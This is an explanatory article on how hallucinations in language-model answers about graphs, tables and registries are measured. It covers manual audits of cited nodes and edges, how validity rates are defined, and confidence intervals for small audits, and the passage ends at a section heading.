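# Measuring hallucination in language-model answers about structured data: manual audits and automatic checks

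## What does it mean to check an answer against a source structure?

A large language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text and then generates text, including answers to questions. Many people now ask these models about structured data, such as a table of clinical trials, a company registry, or a graph of linked facts. The answers read equally well whether or not they match the data. Researchers call a mismatch a hallucination.

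A user can measure hallucination about structured data directly by asking the model to name the entries behind its answer and then looking up each one. In *G-Retriever*, He, Tian and colleagues (2024) did this by hand for 100 answers. The source structure is the graph, table, database or registry that an answer is checked against. A claimed item is a single node, edge, record or identifier that the answer presents as part of that structure. The item is valid if it exists there as the answer describes it.

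### Hallucination relative to a source

The word "hallucination" has changed its meaning several times. Researchers in machine translation first applied it to translations unrelated to the source sentence. In summarization it came to cover any passage that the document did not support, even if it was true, and later many authors used it for any fluent falsehood. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, illustrate the confusion with an example. A model is given a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, it replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who studies summarization might call the reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who tests general knowledge might call it correct.

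Their remedy is to make the evaluator specify three things in advance: a reference world (what counts as true for the test), a view (the part of that world the model can see) and a conflict policy (which source takes precedence when two disagree). A truth function T then labels each claim c in an answer to a question x as true, false or unknown. The answer contains a hallucination if and only if T(x, c) = false for at least one of its claims.

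The label "unknown" covers claims that can't be confirmed or refuted from the reference, and Liu, Gangal and colleagues do not automatically count those as hallucinations. Cited items rarely need this label. Citing an edge implies that it is in the graph, which can be checked even when the graph isn't enough to determine whether the fact is true in the world.

Hallucinating is different from being wrong about the world. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji et al., 2025) gives the example of a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. If a model is asked where the Games took place according to the document and answers "Paris", it is right about the world but has hallucinated against its source. Conversely, a model whose training data end in September 2023 may name Tokyo as the latest Summer Games. By the end of 2024 that was false, but *HalluLens* does not count it as a hallucination, because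 it agrees with the training data, which the paper treats as part of the reference. A check against structured data uses only the source structure as its reference, so a model that repeats a registry's mistake has cited a valid item.

Some definitions combine the two faults. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations for Large Language Model-based Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, count a response as hallucinated if any statement in it conflicts with objective facts or with the graph facts in the prompt. They report an average hallucination rate of 29.65% across three systems and three question sets. That figure can include responses that matched the graph but were wrong about the world, as well as the reverse.

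### Nodes, edges and triples

Here, a graph consists of things, called nodes, and the labelled links between them, called edges. A node can have attributes, such as a colour or a date. An edge runs from one node to another, and its label names the relation. An edge written as subject, relation, object is called a triple. *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) defines a knowledge graph as a set of entities, a set of relations and a set of triples that connect them.

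A scene graph describes a single picture in this way. Here is an invented one with three nodes and two edges:

| Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| elephant (grey, large) | in | bushes (green) |
| bushes (green) | on | grass (dry) |

The direction of a relation is part of the fact. The triple (bushes, in, elephant) has the same nodes and relation as the first row but describes a very different picture. Facts in tables and registries can also be written as triples. For example, a registry row that gives a company's seat as Oslo amounts to (company, seat, Oslo).

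Most language models take in a graph as text. He et al. write it as two lists, one of numbered nodes with their attributes and one of edges, each given as the number of its start node, the relation, and the number of its end node. A model can then refer to a node as "node 0" or as "the elephant", so a checker has to recognize both.

### The five steps of a check

Suppose a user asks which animal is in the bushes. The model answers that it is an elephant and cites two nodes, elephant and bushes, and two edges, (elephant, in, bushes) and (elephant, on, grass). The second edge is false. The graph has the bushes on the grass and no edge between the elephant and the grass.

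To check this answer, a person or program has to get the model to name its items, extract them from the answer, match them to entries in the source structure, look up those entries, and add up the results.

Whether an answer names specific items depends mostly on the wording of the prompt. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, used a prompt that requires a line with the answer, followed by a list of evidence in which each line gives a subject, a relation and an object taken from the supplied facts. Without such a requirement, the checker may receive only a paragraph of prose.

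Extraction turns the answer into a list of claimed items, four of them in the elephant example. Extraction is easy when the model keeps to the format. If the model had written "an elephant in some bushes on the grass", the checker would have to decide whether the elephant or the bushes are on the grass. Liu, Gangal and colleagues treat such decisions as part of designing an evaluation, and they warn against turning a hedged statement into an unhedged one during extraction. Canedo's program recognizes six ways of writing a citation, including arrows and ordinary sentences.

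Next the checker has to match each extracted item to an entry in the source structure. "Bush", "the bushes" and "node 1" may all refer to the same node. If the matching rules are too strict, the check reports correct items as hallucinated (false flags), and if they are too loose, it passes wrong items (missed faults). Canedo got false flags when the prompt presented the graph in Cypher, a language for graph databases. The models cited triples in Cypher notation, but the program compared plain-language labels, so correct citations scored zero. Fixing the matching raised the measured share of good citations for that format from 0.686 to 0.839 on the same answers.

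A program that checks an answer against the graph has to look for the whole triple. The graph contains the elephant, the bushes and the edge (elephant, in, bushes), but not the edge (elephant, on, grass). Because it also contains some grass and a relation called "on", a program that looked for the parts separately would accept the false edge.

Three of the four claimed items are valid, so the item validity rate is 75%, with 100% for nodes and 50% for edges. The fully valid rate is the share of answers in which every claimed item is valid. This answer is not fully valid because one of its edges is invalid. Canedo reports a variant of the item validity rate that covers only triples. On average, across six models and seven ways of writing down the graph, 85% of the cited triples matched the supplied graph.

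In a manual audit, people compare the items with the source structure. In a look-up check, a program compares them using fixed rules. A model checker uses another language model or a trained classifier to make the judgement.

### Four questions about one answer

Reports of hallucination rates often conflate four questions: whether the item exists, whether its relation and attributes are right, whether it supports the answer, and whether the answer is correct.

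An item cited in an answer is valid only if it exists in the source structure as described. An answer might cite "the brown elephant" when the elephant in the structure is another colour, or (grass, on, bushes) when the structure contains (bushes, on, grass). A check that compares only names will pass both errors.

Support is a stricter requirement than validity: a statement is supported only if it follows from the valid items cited for it. Suppose the user asks what the elephant is eating, and the model answers "the bushes", citing the elephant, the bushes and the edge (elephant, in, bushes). All three items exist, and the edge has the right relation and direction, so the item validity rate is 100%. But an elephant can be in the bushes without eating them, so the answer is unsupported.

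Zhu and colleagues found a case of this kind. The question asked for a business conference sponsored by PLS Inc. The triples in the prompt showed that PLS Inc sponsored MarketMakers and that MarketMakers was a business conference. The model instead chose Dealmakers Expo, another event with the same sponsor, on the ground that it sounded business-focused. The graph contained that sponsorship, but the answer lacked a triple for the type of event, and looking up the sponsorship would not have revealed the gap.

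An answer can also be fully supported and still contain an invalid item. In the first elephant example, the edge (elephant, in, bushes) is enough to support the answer, so the false edge isn't needed. *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs* (2025) includes a question whose full answer path has three edges, but the answer, guitar, follows from just one: (Francis Lickerish, instrument, guitar). A model that got one of the other two edges wrong would score lower on validity, but its answer would still be supported.

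Liu, Zhou and Wang point out that correct answers alone do not show that a model used the graph, because the model may already know the answer. Canedo's results support this. When Canedo replaced the right graph with an unrelated one and let the models use their own knowledge, they scored 0.551 on questions they could already answer without a graph and 0.006 on those they could not. The score runs from 0 to 1 and measures overlap with the expected answer. Canedo therefore grades the answer and its citations separately. A correct answer with invented triples suggests that the model remembered the answer and made up the evidence, while a wrong answer with real triples suggests that it found relevant facts but failed to put them together.

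*KG-Guard* (Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz, 2026) shows that an answer can exist in the source graph and still be wrong. Its software allowed the model to return only nodes from the graph in its prompt or reply "unknown". Every returned node therefore existed and would have passed an existence check, yet 49%, 72% and 72% of the returned nodes on three test sets were wrong answers.

### The whole graph or the part shown

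Large graphs do not fit into a prompt, so a retrieval program usually selects a part that looks relevant, and only that part goes into the prompt. In the scene graphs that He and colleagues used, retrieval cut the average from 19 nodes to 5. The answer can then be checked against either the full graph or the retrieved part.

Suppose retrieval gives the model the elephant, the bushes and the edge between them, but leaves out the grass, and the model still cites (bushes, on, grass). The item is valid against the whole graph but invalid against the part the model was shown, so the model must have guessed it or filled it in from general knowledge. The reverse can happen when the model works from an old extract. If a company director has since left, an answer that names them as director is valid against the extract but invalid against the current registry.

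The right reference depends on what the hallucination rate is for. A user who wants to know whether the cited records exist needs answers checked against the whole structure, while a developer who wants to know whether the model keeps to its evidence needs them checked against the part the model was shown, which Canedo used. A published rate is hard to interpret unless the paper states which reference it used.

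The choice also affects whether errors are attributed to the model or to retrieval. In the tests by Sawczyn and colleagues, the part shown to the model contained a right answer for only 63%, 40% and 48% of the questions in the three sets. For the remaining questions, the model had no right node to choose, and any node it returned counted as hallucinated. Some of those errors were due to retrieval. But where a right answer was present, between 39% and 43% of the model's answers were still wrong, so retrieval does not explain all the errors.

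Neither reference contains every fact about the world. *Constrained Entity Selection under Partial Knowledge for LLM-Based Knowledge Graph QA* (2026) makes the common assumption that every triple in the graph is true but some true facts are missing. A source structure's coverage is the share of the real facts that it contains. When coverage is incomplete, a claim that is not in the graph may still be true. The elephant may well be standing on the grass, but the model was wrong to cite an edge that the graph does not contain.

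### Why structured sources allow exact checks

With free text, even the last step of a check takes interpretation. Suppose a ranger reports that the animal retreated into the undergrowth. Two careful readers could disagree about whether this supports the statement that an elephant is in the bushes, and a program would need some model of meaning to decide. With a graph, once the checker has matched an item to the form in which the graph stores it, the last step is to look up whether the edge is there, which gives the same result whoever does it.

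Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *HalluWorld*, build a benchmark on this property. Their test worlds are small grids with objects, chess positions, and the file systems of working computers. For the grids and chess positions, a program holds the complete state and computes the right answer from it. Because the state is explicit, they can change what the model is shown without changing what is true, for example by presenting the same grid as a list of objects or as a drawing made of characters. In the file-system tests, the model has to reply in a fixed format, and fixed rules score the reply with no human or model as judge. The fixed format removes most of the work of extraction and matching, which an answer in ordinary prose would still require even if the look-up that follows is exact.

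## How does a manual audit of cited nodes and edges work, and what has it found?

When a model answers in ordinary prose, a person can pick out the nodes and edges it cites and match them to the graph, which a program would struggle to do. In their tests of G-Retriever, a system for answering questions about graphs, He and colleagues audited 100 answers this way. They wanted to know whether language models invent parts of a graph, as they invent facts in text, and whether retrieval reduces the problem.

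### The 2024 audit of scene-graph answers

The audit used SceneGraphs, a set of 100,000 scene graphs that He and colleagues sampled from GQA, a collection of questions about pictures. The graphs average 19 nodes and 68 edges. Each node records an object's name, any attributes, and its position in the picture.

The questions in SceneGraphs have short expected answers, which a program can score. For the audit, the authors also prompted the models to list the nodes or edges that supported their answers. These lists had no standard answers and no fixed wording, so the authors checked by hand whether each cited node and edge existed in the graph. They compared G-Retriever with a simpler baseline.

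| Measure | Baseline | G-Retriever |
|---|---|---|
| Valid nodes | 31% | 77% |
| Valid edges | 12% | 76% |
| Fully valid answers | 8% | 62% |

The paper's main text describes this as a 54% reduction in hallucinations. That figure is the rise in the fully valid rate, from 8% to 62%, which is 54 percentage points. The share of answers with at least one invalid item fell from 92% to 38%, a relative reduction of 59%. Invalid nodes fell by two thirds and invalid edges by almost three quarters.

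G-Retriever's own error rate is still high. Almost one in four of the nodes it cited did not exist, even though the prompt listed only five nodes on average.

### The deer and the elephant

He and colleagues print both systems' answers to one question, which asks what kind of animal is in the bushes. The baseline answered that it was a deer and listed two nodes, the deer and the bushes. It also listed three edges, which ran from the deer to the bushes, from the deer to the grass, and from the bushes to the grass. He and colleagues label this an incorrect response with hallucinated nodes and edges.

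G-Retriever answered that the animal was an elephant. It listed the elephant as a node and cited an edge between the elephant and the bushes as evidence that the elephant was in them. The G-Retriever paper labels the response correct and its references accurate.

An auditor has to make several decisions even in this short example. The baseline mentions grass in two edges but doesn't list it as a node. If the auditor counts only listed nodes, one of two is valid, because the bushes exist and the deer does not. If the auditor also counts the grass, one or two of the three nodes are valid, depending on whether the graph contains grass.

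The baseline's edges also lack relations. The edge "bushes to grass", for example, doesn't show whether the bushes are on the grass, behind it or to the left of it. An auditor could accept any edge between the two nodes or reject the item as incomplete. Accepting any edge makes lucky guesses more likely to pass. The graph's 68 edges connect at most 68 of the 342 ordered pairs that 19 nodes can form, so a model that picked two real nodes at random would pass up to a fifth of the time.

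G-Retriever calls the elephant "Node 1" and places it in the first line of the graph, but in the authors' text format, a complete graph starts with node 0. "Node 1" might therefore be a wrong identifier, or just the first entry in the model's own list. The authors accepted the item, which suggests that they matched nodes by name, but we can't tell from one example what rule they applied to the other answers.

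The audit did not test whether the graph supported the claims in an answer, and another demonstration in the same paper shows what it could miss. Asked for an educational tour of Benjamin Franklin's inventions, G-Retriever named Prokop Diviš, whom the graph lists as an inventor of the lightning rod. It added that Diviš developed the first electric generator and that Franklin worked on the lightning rod with Thomas Jefferson. Neither claim is in the graph text printed with the answer. An auditor who checked only the names of Diviš, Franklin and the lightning rod would miss both.

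### What each system received

The two systems got the graph in different forms, and this probably explains much of the gap between them.

To build the baseline, He and colleagues adapted MiniGPT-4, a system that connects a language model to images. A graph neural network, which computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each node from the node itself and its neighbours, compressed the whole graph into a single vector. The language model received this vector alongside the question, as if it were an extra word. The researchers trained the graph network and left the language model unchanged. The baseline had no written list to copy names from, so it had to recover "elephant" and "bushes" from the numbers. The researchers suggest that it hallucinated because it could not recall the whole graph from one vector.

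G-Retriever received a vector too, but it also received part of the graph as text. To choose that part, a program first compares the question with every node and edge and picks the three most similar of each. These items earn prizes, with larger prizes for closer matches. The program then looks for the connected part S of the graph with the highest value of

(prizes of the nodes in S) + (prizes of the edges in S) − C × (number of edges in S).

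C is a fixed penalty per edge, set to 1 for scene graphs, that keeps the selection small. The program may still include an edge with no prize if it joins two valuable nodes. Selection reduced the average text of a scene graph from 1,396 tokens (the word pieces a model reads) to 235. The language model then received the selected part both as text and as a vector.

The audit therefore compares two ways of supplying a graph to the same kind of language model. It can't separate the effect of retrieval from the effect of giving the model the graph as text, because G-Retriever did both and the baseline did neither. A third system, given the whole graph as text, would have helped to separate them.

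He et al. left out such a system because, they said, graphs written as text consistently exceed the model's input limit. This is true of the paper's large knowledge graphs, which average about 100,000 tokens. The reason is less convincing for scene graphs, because an average one exceeds the 512-token maximum they set for text but fits easily within the 4,096 tokens the model can accept.

G-Retriever's accuracy tests on SceneGraphs include models that received the graph as text. With no training and an instruction to think step by step, one such model answered 53% of the questions correctly. GraphToken, a trained method that supplies the graph as a vector much as the audited baseline does, reached 49%, and G-Retriever reached 81%. A text baseline might therefore have narrowed the gap in validity, but the audit did not include one.

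The G-Retriever paper tested the system on WebQSP, a set of questions about a large knowledge graph, removing each part in turn. The full system gave a correct top answer to 70% of the questions. This fell to 57% without the text, 64% without retrieval, and 55% without the graph network. Repeating the experiment with validity as the outcome would show which of these parts prevents invented nodes and edges.

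### A language model from 2023

He and colleagues name Llama2-7b as the language model in their general setup but don't mention it when describing the audit. Meta released the model in July 2023, and it has seven billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. By December 2026 it was more than three years old and far behind current models.

The choice of model clearly affects answer accuracy. In the same paper, G-Retriever's score on WebQSP rose from 70% to 76% with a switch to a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. In *Towards a Learnable Retriever for Textual Graph Question Answering*, Jin, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested a variant of G-Retriever that scored 74% with Llama 2 and 79% with the newer Llama-3-8B. Neither paper measured how the validity of cited items changed with the model.

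The rates of 31% and 77% therefore describe one small, older model. The direction of the difference is more likely than the exact rates to hold for newer models, since any model can copy a name more easily from a list than from a compressed vector. The size of the difference for a current model is unknown.

### What the 2024 paper leaves out

The paper does not make clear how many answers each system gave. The main text refers to "100 responses from both our method and the baseline", which could mean 100 from each or 100 in total, and the appendix is just as ambiguous. The percentages fit both readings, since fully valid rates of 8% and 62% could be 8 and 62 answers out of 100, or 4 and 31 out of 50.

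He and colleagues also do not report how many nodes and edges the answers cited, or how they calculated an overall rate from those counts. Suppose one answer cites ten nodes, all invented, and another cites a single valid node. Pooling the nodes gives a validity rate of 1 in 11, or 9%, while averaging the two answers' rates gives 50%. "Fraction of valid nodes" could mean either figure.

A model could follow the instruction to list "nodes or edges" without citing any edges, so the edge rate may rest on fewer answers than the node rate. The paper also has no rule for whether an answer that cites nothing, and therefore contains no invalid item, counts as fully valid.

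The authors say only that they examined the responses manually. They do not report how many people took part, whether two people checked the same answer, how often the auditors agreed, or whether the auditors knew which system had written each answer. Hiding the system's identity from them might have been hard. In the printed example, the baseline gives a bare list while G-Retriever explains each item, so an auditor could soon learn to tell them apart.

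Some of the settings are also unclear. The general setup limits the model's output to 32 tokens, but both printed answers are longer, so the audit must have used a different limit. Other settings may have changed too. The paper doesn't explain how the questions were chosen.

Different scoring rules could change each rate by several percentage points, and the sample is small enough that chance could also affect the results. These effects are unlikely to explain the rise from 12% to 76% in valid edges. The audit is good evidence that G-Retriever cited far more real nodes and edges than the baseline, but weaker evidence for the exact percentages.

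### An audit from text to graph

Auditors can also check a graph that a language model has built from text, by comparing its nodes and edges with passages of that text. Abolhasani, Ba and colleagues (2026), in *Traceable Context-Enriched Knowledge Graph Generation with Induced Schemas*, audited TRACE-KG this way. TRACE-KG turns technical documents into graphs and stores a link from each edge to the passage it came from, so an auditor knows where to look.

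The audit covered graphs that TRACE-KG had built from 25 articles using OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025). The articles come from a test set that includes factual statements about each article, 375 in total for these 25. For each statement, a program retrieved part of the graph, and a language model judged whether that part supported the statement. Abolhasani and colleagues then took 32 relations from checks that had succeeded and 32 from checks that had failed. They graded each relation's subject, relation and object by hand, making 96 judgements per group.

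The audit used four grades for each element of a triple. An element is grounded if the passage supports it explicitly and accurately, and over-generalized if it is correct but less specific than the passage. It is distorted if the passage contains it with a different meaning, and hallucinated if it has no basis in the passage. In an invented example, the passage reads "When the valve is closed, the pump overheats the motor." The triple (pump, overheats, motor) drops the condition about the valve, so its relation is distorted. If the triple had "machine" instead of "pump", its subject would be over-generalized, and if it had "gearbox" instead of "motor", its object would be hallucinated.

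| Fact check | Element | Grounded | Over-generalized | Distorted | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | Subject | 30 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Succeeded | Relation | 28 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Succeeded | Object | 30 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Failed | Subject | 27 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Failed | Relation | 23 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Failed | Object | 27 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

In total, 88 of 96 elements were grounded where the fact check had succeeded, and 77 of 96 where it had failed. The auditors found no hallucinated elements in the first group and four in the second. Relations had the most faults in both groups.

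The validity rate in the four-grade audit depends on which departures from the passage count as faults. Among the elements from failed checks, 96% pass if only hallucinated elements count as faults, and 80% pass if every departure does. Readers of an audit with only two grades, such as the one for G-Retriever, need to know which departures it counts as faults.

The share of triples that are fully grounded is lower than the share of grounded elements, because a single faulty element means the triple is not fully grounded. Abolhasani and colleagues do not report the rate for triples, but we can calculate its possible range from their counts. In the failed group, 19 elements were faulty. Nine of these were relations, and each triple has only one relation, so at least nine of the 32 triples had a fault and at most 23 were fully grounded. If every fault was in a different triple, only 13 were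 fully grounded. The rate was therefore between 41% and 72% for the failed group, and between 75% and 88% for the successful group.

About 91% of the fact checks succeeded, but half of the sample comes from failures, so the two groups should be weighted by how often each outcome occurred. This gives about 91% of elements grounded, compared with 86% (165 of 192) from simple pooling.

Abolhasani and colleagues conclude that hallucination is not the main way the system fails. Their counts support this for the relations they examined, where distorted and over-generalized elements outnumbered invented ones. But a fact check can also fail because the graph lacks the relevant fact or the program retrieved the wrong part of the graph, and grading relations that are in the graph cannot measure those failures. Abolhasani and colleagues also do not explain how they picked a relation from each failed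 check, how many people graded the relations, or how well the graders agreed.

TRACE-KG merges different names for the same thing into one node. Its developers checked 249 of its decisions about merging and editing nodes and judged 222 (89%) correct. To look for omissions, they also examined 120 finished nodes and found nine duplicates that the system should have merged. The first check would have missed these because it covered only actions the system had taken. Duplicates also matter to anyone who audits answers against such a graph, since a cited edge may be attached to a different copy of the node.

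### Function calls in a software project

Programmers can draw a software project as a graph in which functions are nodes and calls between them are edges. In *Effective and Efficient Context Retrieval via Partial Dependency Graph*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a language model to build parts of such a graph. Their tool, DyRetriever, looks for existing code to help a model write a new function. At each step, the language model reads one function and the import statements in its file, then lists the other functions that this one depends on.

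The authors inspected 60 of these steps by hand and counted a step as correct only if the model had accurately identified every dependency. They report that the model succeeded for 93.22% of the functions. No whole number out of 60 gives that percentage (55 would be 91.67% and 56 would be 93.33%). It matches 55 out of 59, so one case may have dropped out of the count, but the paper does not mention an exclusion.

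This standard is stricter than the G-Retriever audit's because it counts missing edges as errors, as well as invented ones. It suits the task, since a programmer needs to know everything that a function calls. Liu and colleagues report that the model sometimes missed dependencies when a function had more than ten, and that it could also make mistakes on functions hundreds of lines long. Only one of the inspected functions had more than ten dependencies, and about 40% had fewer than five, so the sample provides little evidence about the harder cases.

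The figure also leaves out some of the model's mistakes, because a program removed them before the inspection. Liu and colleagues had noticed that the model sometimes made up functions or listed functions from Python's standard library as if they belonged to the project. DyRetriever therefore searches the project for each function name and discards any that it cannot find. Liu and colleagues do not report how many it discarded, so it is unknown how often the model made up functions before this step.

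They compare their result with accuracies of 77.4% to 99.2% reported elsewhere for conventional programs that trace function calls. This comparison shows only that the figures are in a similar range, because the functions and scoring were not the same. They also ran DyRetriever with three language models but do not say which produced the 60 steps.

### A recent count that depends on the final answer

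In work published in late 2026, Jin and colleagues trained a language model, again Llama 2, to select useful nodes from part of a graph and pass them to a second model, which writes the answer. The selecting model sometimes names nodes that were not in the part it was shown. A program counted these on WebQSP and gave a hallucination rate of 4.97% for cited nodes, which looks similar to the earlier figures but measures something different.

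The program counts a node as hallucinated only if the node was absent from the part of the graph shown and is not itself a correct answer, and the second model's final answer was wrong. If the final answer was right, the program counts none of the nodes selected for that question, even invented ones. The final answers were right for 77% of the questions, so all the counted nodes come from the other 23%. If those questions had as many selected nodes on average as the rest, about a fifth of their nodes were hallucinated by this definition.

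One of the printed examples asks where Kennedy's inaugural address took place. The list that reaches the second model has ten nodes, five of which were not in the part of the graph that the first model saw: Washington D.C., Capitol Building, United States, 1961 Presidential Inauguration and United States Capitol Building. A validity check against that part would mark all five as invalid, but under the rule that Jin and colleagues use, none of them counts if the final answer is right.

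A human auditor might dispute one of the five. The example treats "1961 presidential inauguration" as a separate node, but it is probably a shortened name for "John F. Kennedy 1961 presidential inauguration", which is a node in the part shown.

Jin and colleagues justify their rule by arguing that invented evidence matters only to the extent that it affects the answer. The extra nodes raised the share of questions for which the selection contained a correct answer from 75% to 80%. But the 4.97% figure does not measure how much of the cited evidence is in the graph, and comparing it with G-Retriever's 23% of invalid nodes does not show progress.

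### What an audit report should state

Gkatzia, Huidrom and colleagues (2025) surveyed 64 studies from 2019 to 2024 in which people evaluated hallucinations, and found substantial variation in definitions, terminology and practice. Because readers have no shared convention for filling in missing details, a report on an audit of cited items has to supply its own definitions.

A report of a manual audit should start with what the auditors checked. Readers need to know the exact model and its settings, the prompt, the format in which the model received the graph, and the reference the auditors compared the answers against. If a program removed or corrected items before the auditors saw them, the report should give the number of items before and after that step.

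The next details concern the sample: how the authors chose the questions, how many answers came from each system, and whether they deliberately included more failures than would occur in normal use. If they did, an overall rate has to be weighted to correct for the extra failures.

The scoring rules should include at least one worked example, printed next to the relevant part of the graph. The rules should also cover alternative names, wrong numbers, missing relations, reversed edges, repeated items and answers that cite nothing. If omissions matter for the task, the auditors also need a rule for deciding which items an answer should have contained.

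Audits should report counts as well as percentages so that readers know the denominator, for example "55 of 59, with one case excluded because the file was missing" rather than only "93.22%". Counts for each answer are even better, because errors in the same answer tend to occur together, which affects how precise the rate is.

Finally, the report should describe the people who did the audit: how many there were, what they knew about the subject, whether they could tell which system they were judging, how many items two of them checked independently, and how they settled disagreements. Saying only that someone checked the items is of little use. For example, Jin and colleagues inspected another set of nodes selected by a language model and found them "broadly consistent with human judgment", but they give one example and no count.

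All this can fit into a short paragraph. Here is an invented one for a single system:

Two auditors independently checked 50 answers to randomly chosen questions against the complete graph, without knowing which system had written each answer. They matched nodes by name, ignored node numbers, and accepted an edge only if its relation and direction were correct. Of the 140 nodes cited, 112 were valid, as were 63 of the 90 edges. Every answer cited at least one node or edge, but 12 cited no edges. In 29 answers, every cited item was valid. The auditors disagreed on 11 of the 230 items and settled these by discussion.

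With the 230 individual judgements in a public file, another researcher could apply a different matching rule and recalculate the rates without repeating the audit.

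## What does a validity rate tell you, and what does it hide?

In the invented audit of 50 answers, 76% of the cited items were valid (175 of 230), but only 58% of the answers were fully valid. The figures differ because the first is a percentage of items and the second is a percentage of answers.

### Three rates from the same answers

Suppose an audit covers A answers. Answer i cites nᵢ items, of which vᵢ are valid. The auditors can then calculate three rates:

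- pooled item validity rate = (sum of all vᵢ) / (sum of all nᵢ)
- average per-answer rate = (sum of all vᵢ/nᵢ) / A
- fully valid rate = (number of answers with vᵢ = nᵢ) / A

Here is an invented audit in which they differ widely:

| Answer | Items cited | Valid items | Rate for this answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| C | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0% |

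The pooled rate is 20 out of 25, or 80%. The average of the five per-answer rates is 48%. Only answer B is fully valid, so the fully valid rate is 20%.

Answer A dominates the pooled rate because it supplies 20 of the 25 items. If only two of its items had been valid, the pooled rate would have dropped to 16% and the average to 32%, while the fully valid rate would have stayed at 20%.

The pooled rate suits someone who plans to copy cited items into a database and wants to know how many will be real. The average gives the share of valid items to expect in a randomly chosen answer. The fully valid rate tells a user how often they could accept all of an answer's citations without checking them, but it depends heavily on the number of items per answer. If each item has an independent 90% chance of being valid, 81% of answers with two items will be fully valid, compared with 35% of answers with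 ten.

The choice of definition also matters with real data. In *MUCH* (2025), a benchmark of factual claims in several languages, 60.4% of answers contain at least one false claim, and an average of 49.8% of the claims in those answers are false. The same answers therefore have a hallucination rate of 60% if we count answers with any false claim, or 30% if we average the share of false claims per answer (0.604 × 0.498).

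### Different rates under one name

Research on image captions has used rates for both items and answers since at least 2018. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018) introduced CHAIR, which has two versions. One is the share of mentioned objects that are not in the picture, and the other is the share of sentences that mention at least one such object. According to *THRONE* (2024), the figures usually published for the object version are averages over images, although its formula looks like a pooled rate.

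*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) distinguishes the density of hallucinations (the share of claims that are hallucinated) from their frequency (the share of answers with at least one). It also reports a strict version of each, which counts contradicted claims but not unsupported ones. Pooling and averaging can also give different results when scores are combined across tasks. *SOPO* (2026) attributes a mismatch between two papers' scores on one benchmark partly to the fact that one paper averaged its scores over tasks of very different sizes, while the benchmark's own method pools them.

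A rate's name can suggest the opposite of what the rate measures. Donaldson, Balaji and colleagues (2025), in *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA*, tested language models on life-cycle assessment, which estimates a product's environmental impact from raw materials to disposal. Experts sorted the citations in each answer into four groups: correct and relevant, non-existent, real but irrelevant, and real but inaccessible to the reviewer. The paper defines an answer's "hallucination score" as the number of correct citations divided by the total number of citations given. A model's "hallucination rate" is the average of these scores, so a higher rate means more accurate citations.

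Taken literally, this formula gives a model with perfect citations a hallucination rate of 100%. The results must have been calculated the other way around, because the reported rates of up to 40% are the share of citations that were hallucinated, and several models reportedly had none.

Subtracting the score from 100% would not fully solve the problem, because the result would also count irrelevant and inaccessible citations. Suppose an answer has five citations: two correct and relevant, one non-existent, one irrelevant and one inaccessible. The formula gives 40%, so subtraction gives 60%, but only one citation in five is known to be invented. The text after the formula also describes a different calculation, which divides all correct citations by all verifiable ones and gives two out of four, or 50%. A reader can't compare the score with another paper's rate without knowing which citations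 went into the numerator and denominator.

### How precise are the 2024 figures?

If He and colleagues had sampled different questions, their fully valid rates would have differed somewhat from 62% and 8%. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that should capture the true rate in 95% of repeated samples.

The textbook interval for a rate p from n answers is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). It works poorly for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. At exactly 0% its width is zero, which would mean that a handful of answers had settled the matter. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested such intervals on simulated evaluations with known true rates. With 100 data points, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. For a single rate they recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval:

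[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96.

The extra terms move the centre of the interval towards 50% and keep its width above zero even when every answer has the same result. Since it is unclear whether the 2024 audit covered 100 answers per system or 100 in total, here are the intervals for both readings:

| Answers per system | G-Retriever (62%) | Baseline (8%) |
|---|---|---|
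| 100 | 52% to 71% | 4% to 15% |
| 50 | 48% to 74% | 3% to 19% |

The difference between the systems is well above zero at either sample size. Its interval runs from 42 to 64 percentage points with 100 answers per system and from 36 to 67 with 50, using a method of Newcombe's that Bowyer and colleagues mention as better than the textbook one.

A smaller gap could easily be due to chance. If the baseline had scored 50%, the 12-point gap would have been compatible with no real difference between the systems, even with 100 answers from each.

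Comparing the systems question by question can make the result more precise. Some questions are hard for both systems, and taking the difference on each question removes much of that shared variation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) for such a comparison as

√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂),

where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two rates and r is the correlation between the systems' scores. With r = 0.5 and 100 shared questions, the interval for the 12-point gap would run from about 2 to 22 points, which excludes zero. This calculation requires the result for every question, and the 2024 paper gives only totals.

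Small samples also make a perfect score hard to interpret. Donaldson and colleagues reasoned that detecting a hallucination rate of H takes at least 1/H data points, and concluded that the models with no hallucinated citations had rates below roughly 10%. But if errors are independent, a model that invents 10% of its citations has a 35% chance of producing ten real ones out of ten. With about 30 citations, the chance of a perfect score would fall below 5%.

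All these intervals cover only the chance involved in sampling. Mistakes by the auditors add further uncertainty.

### Items in the same answer are not independent

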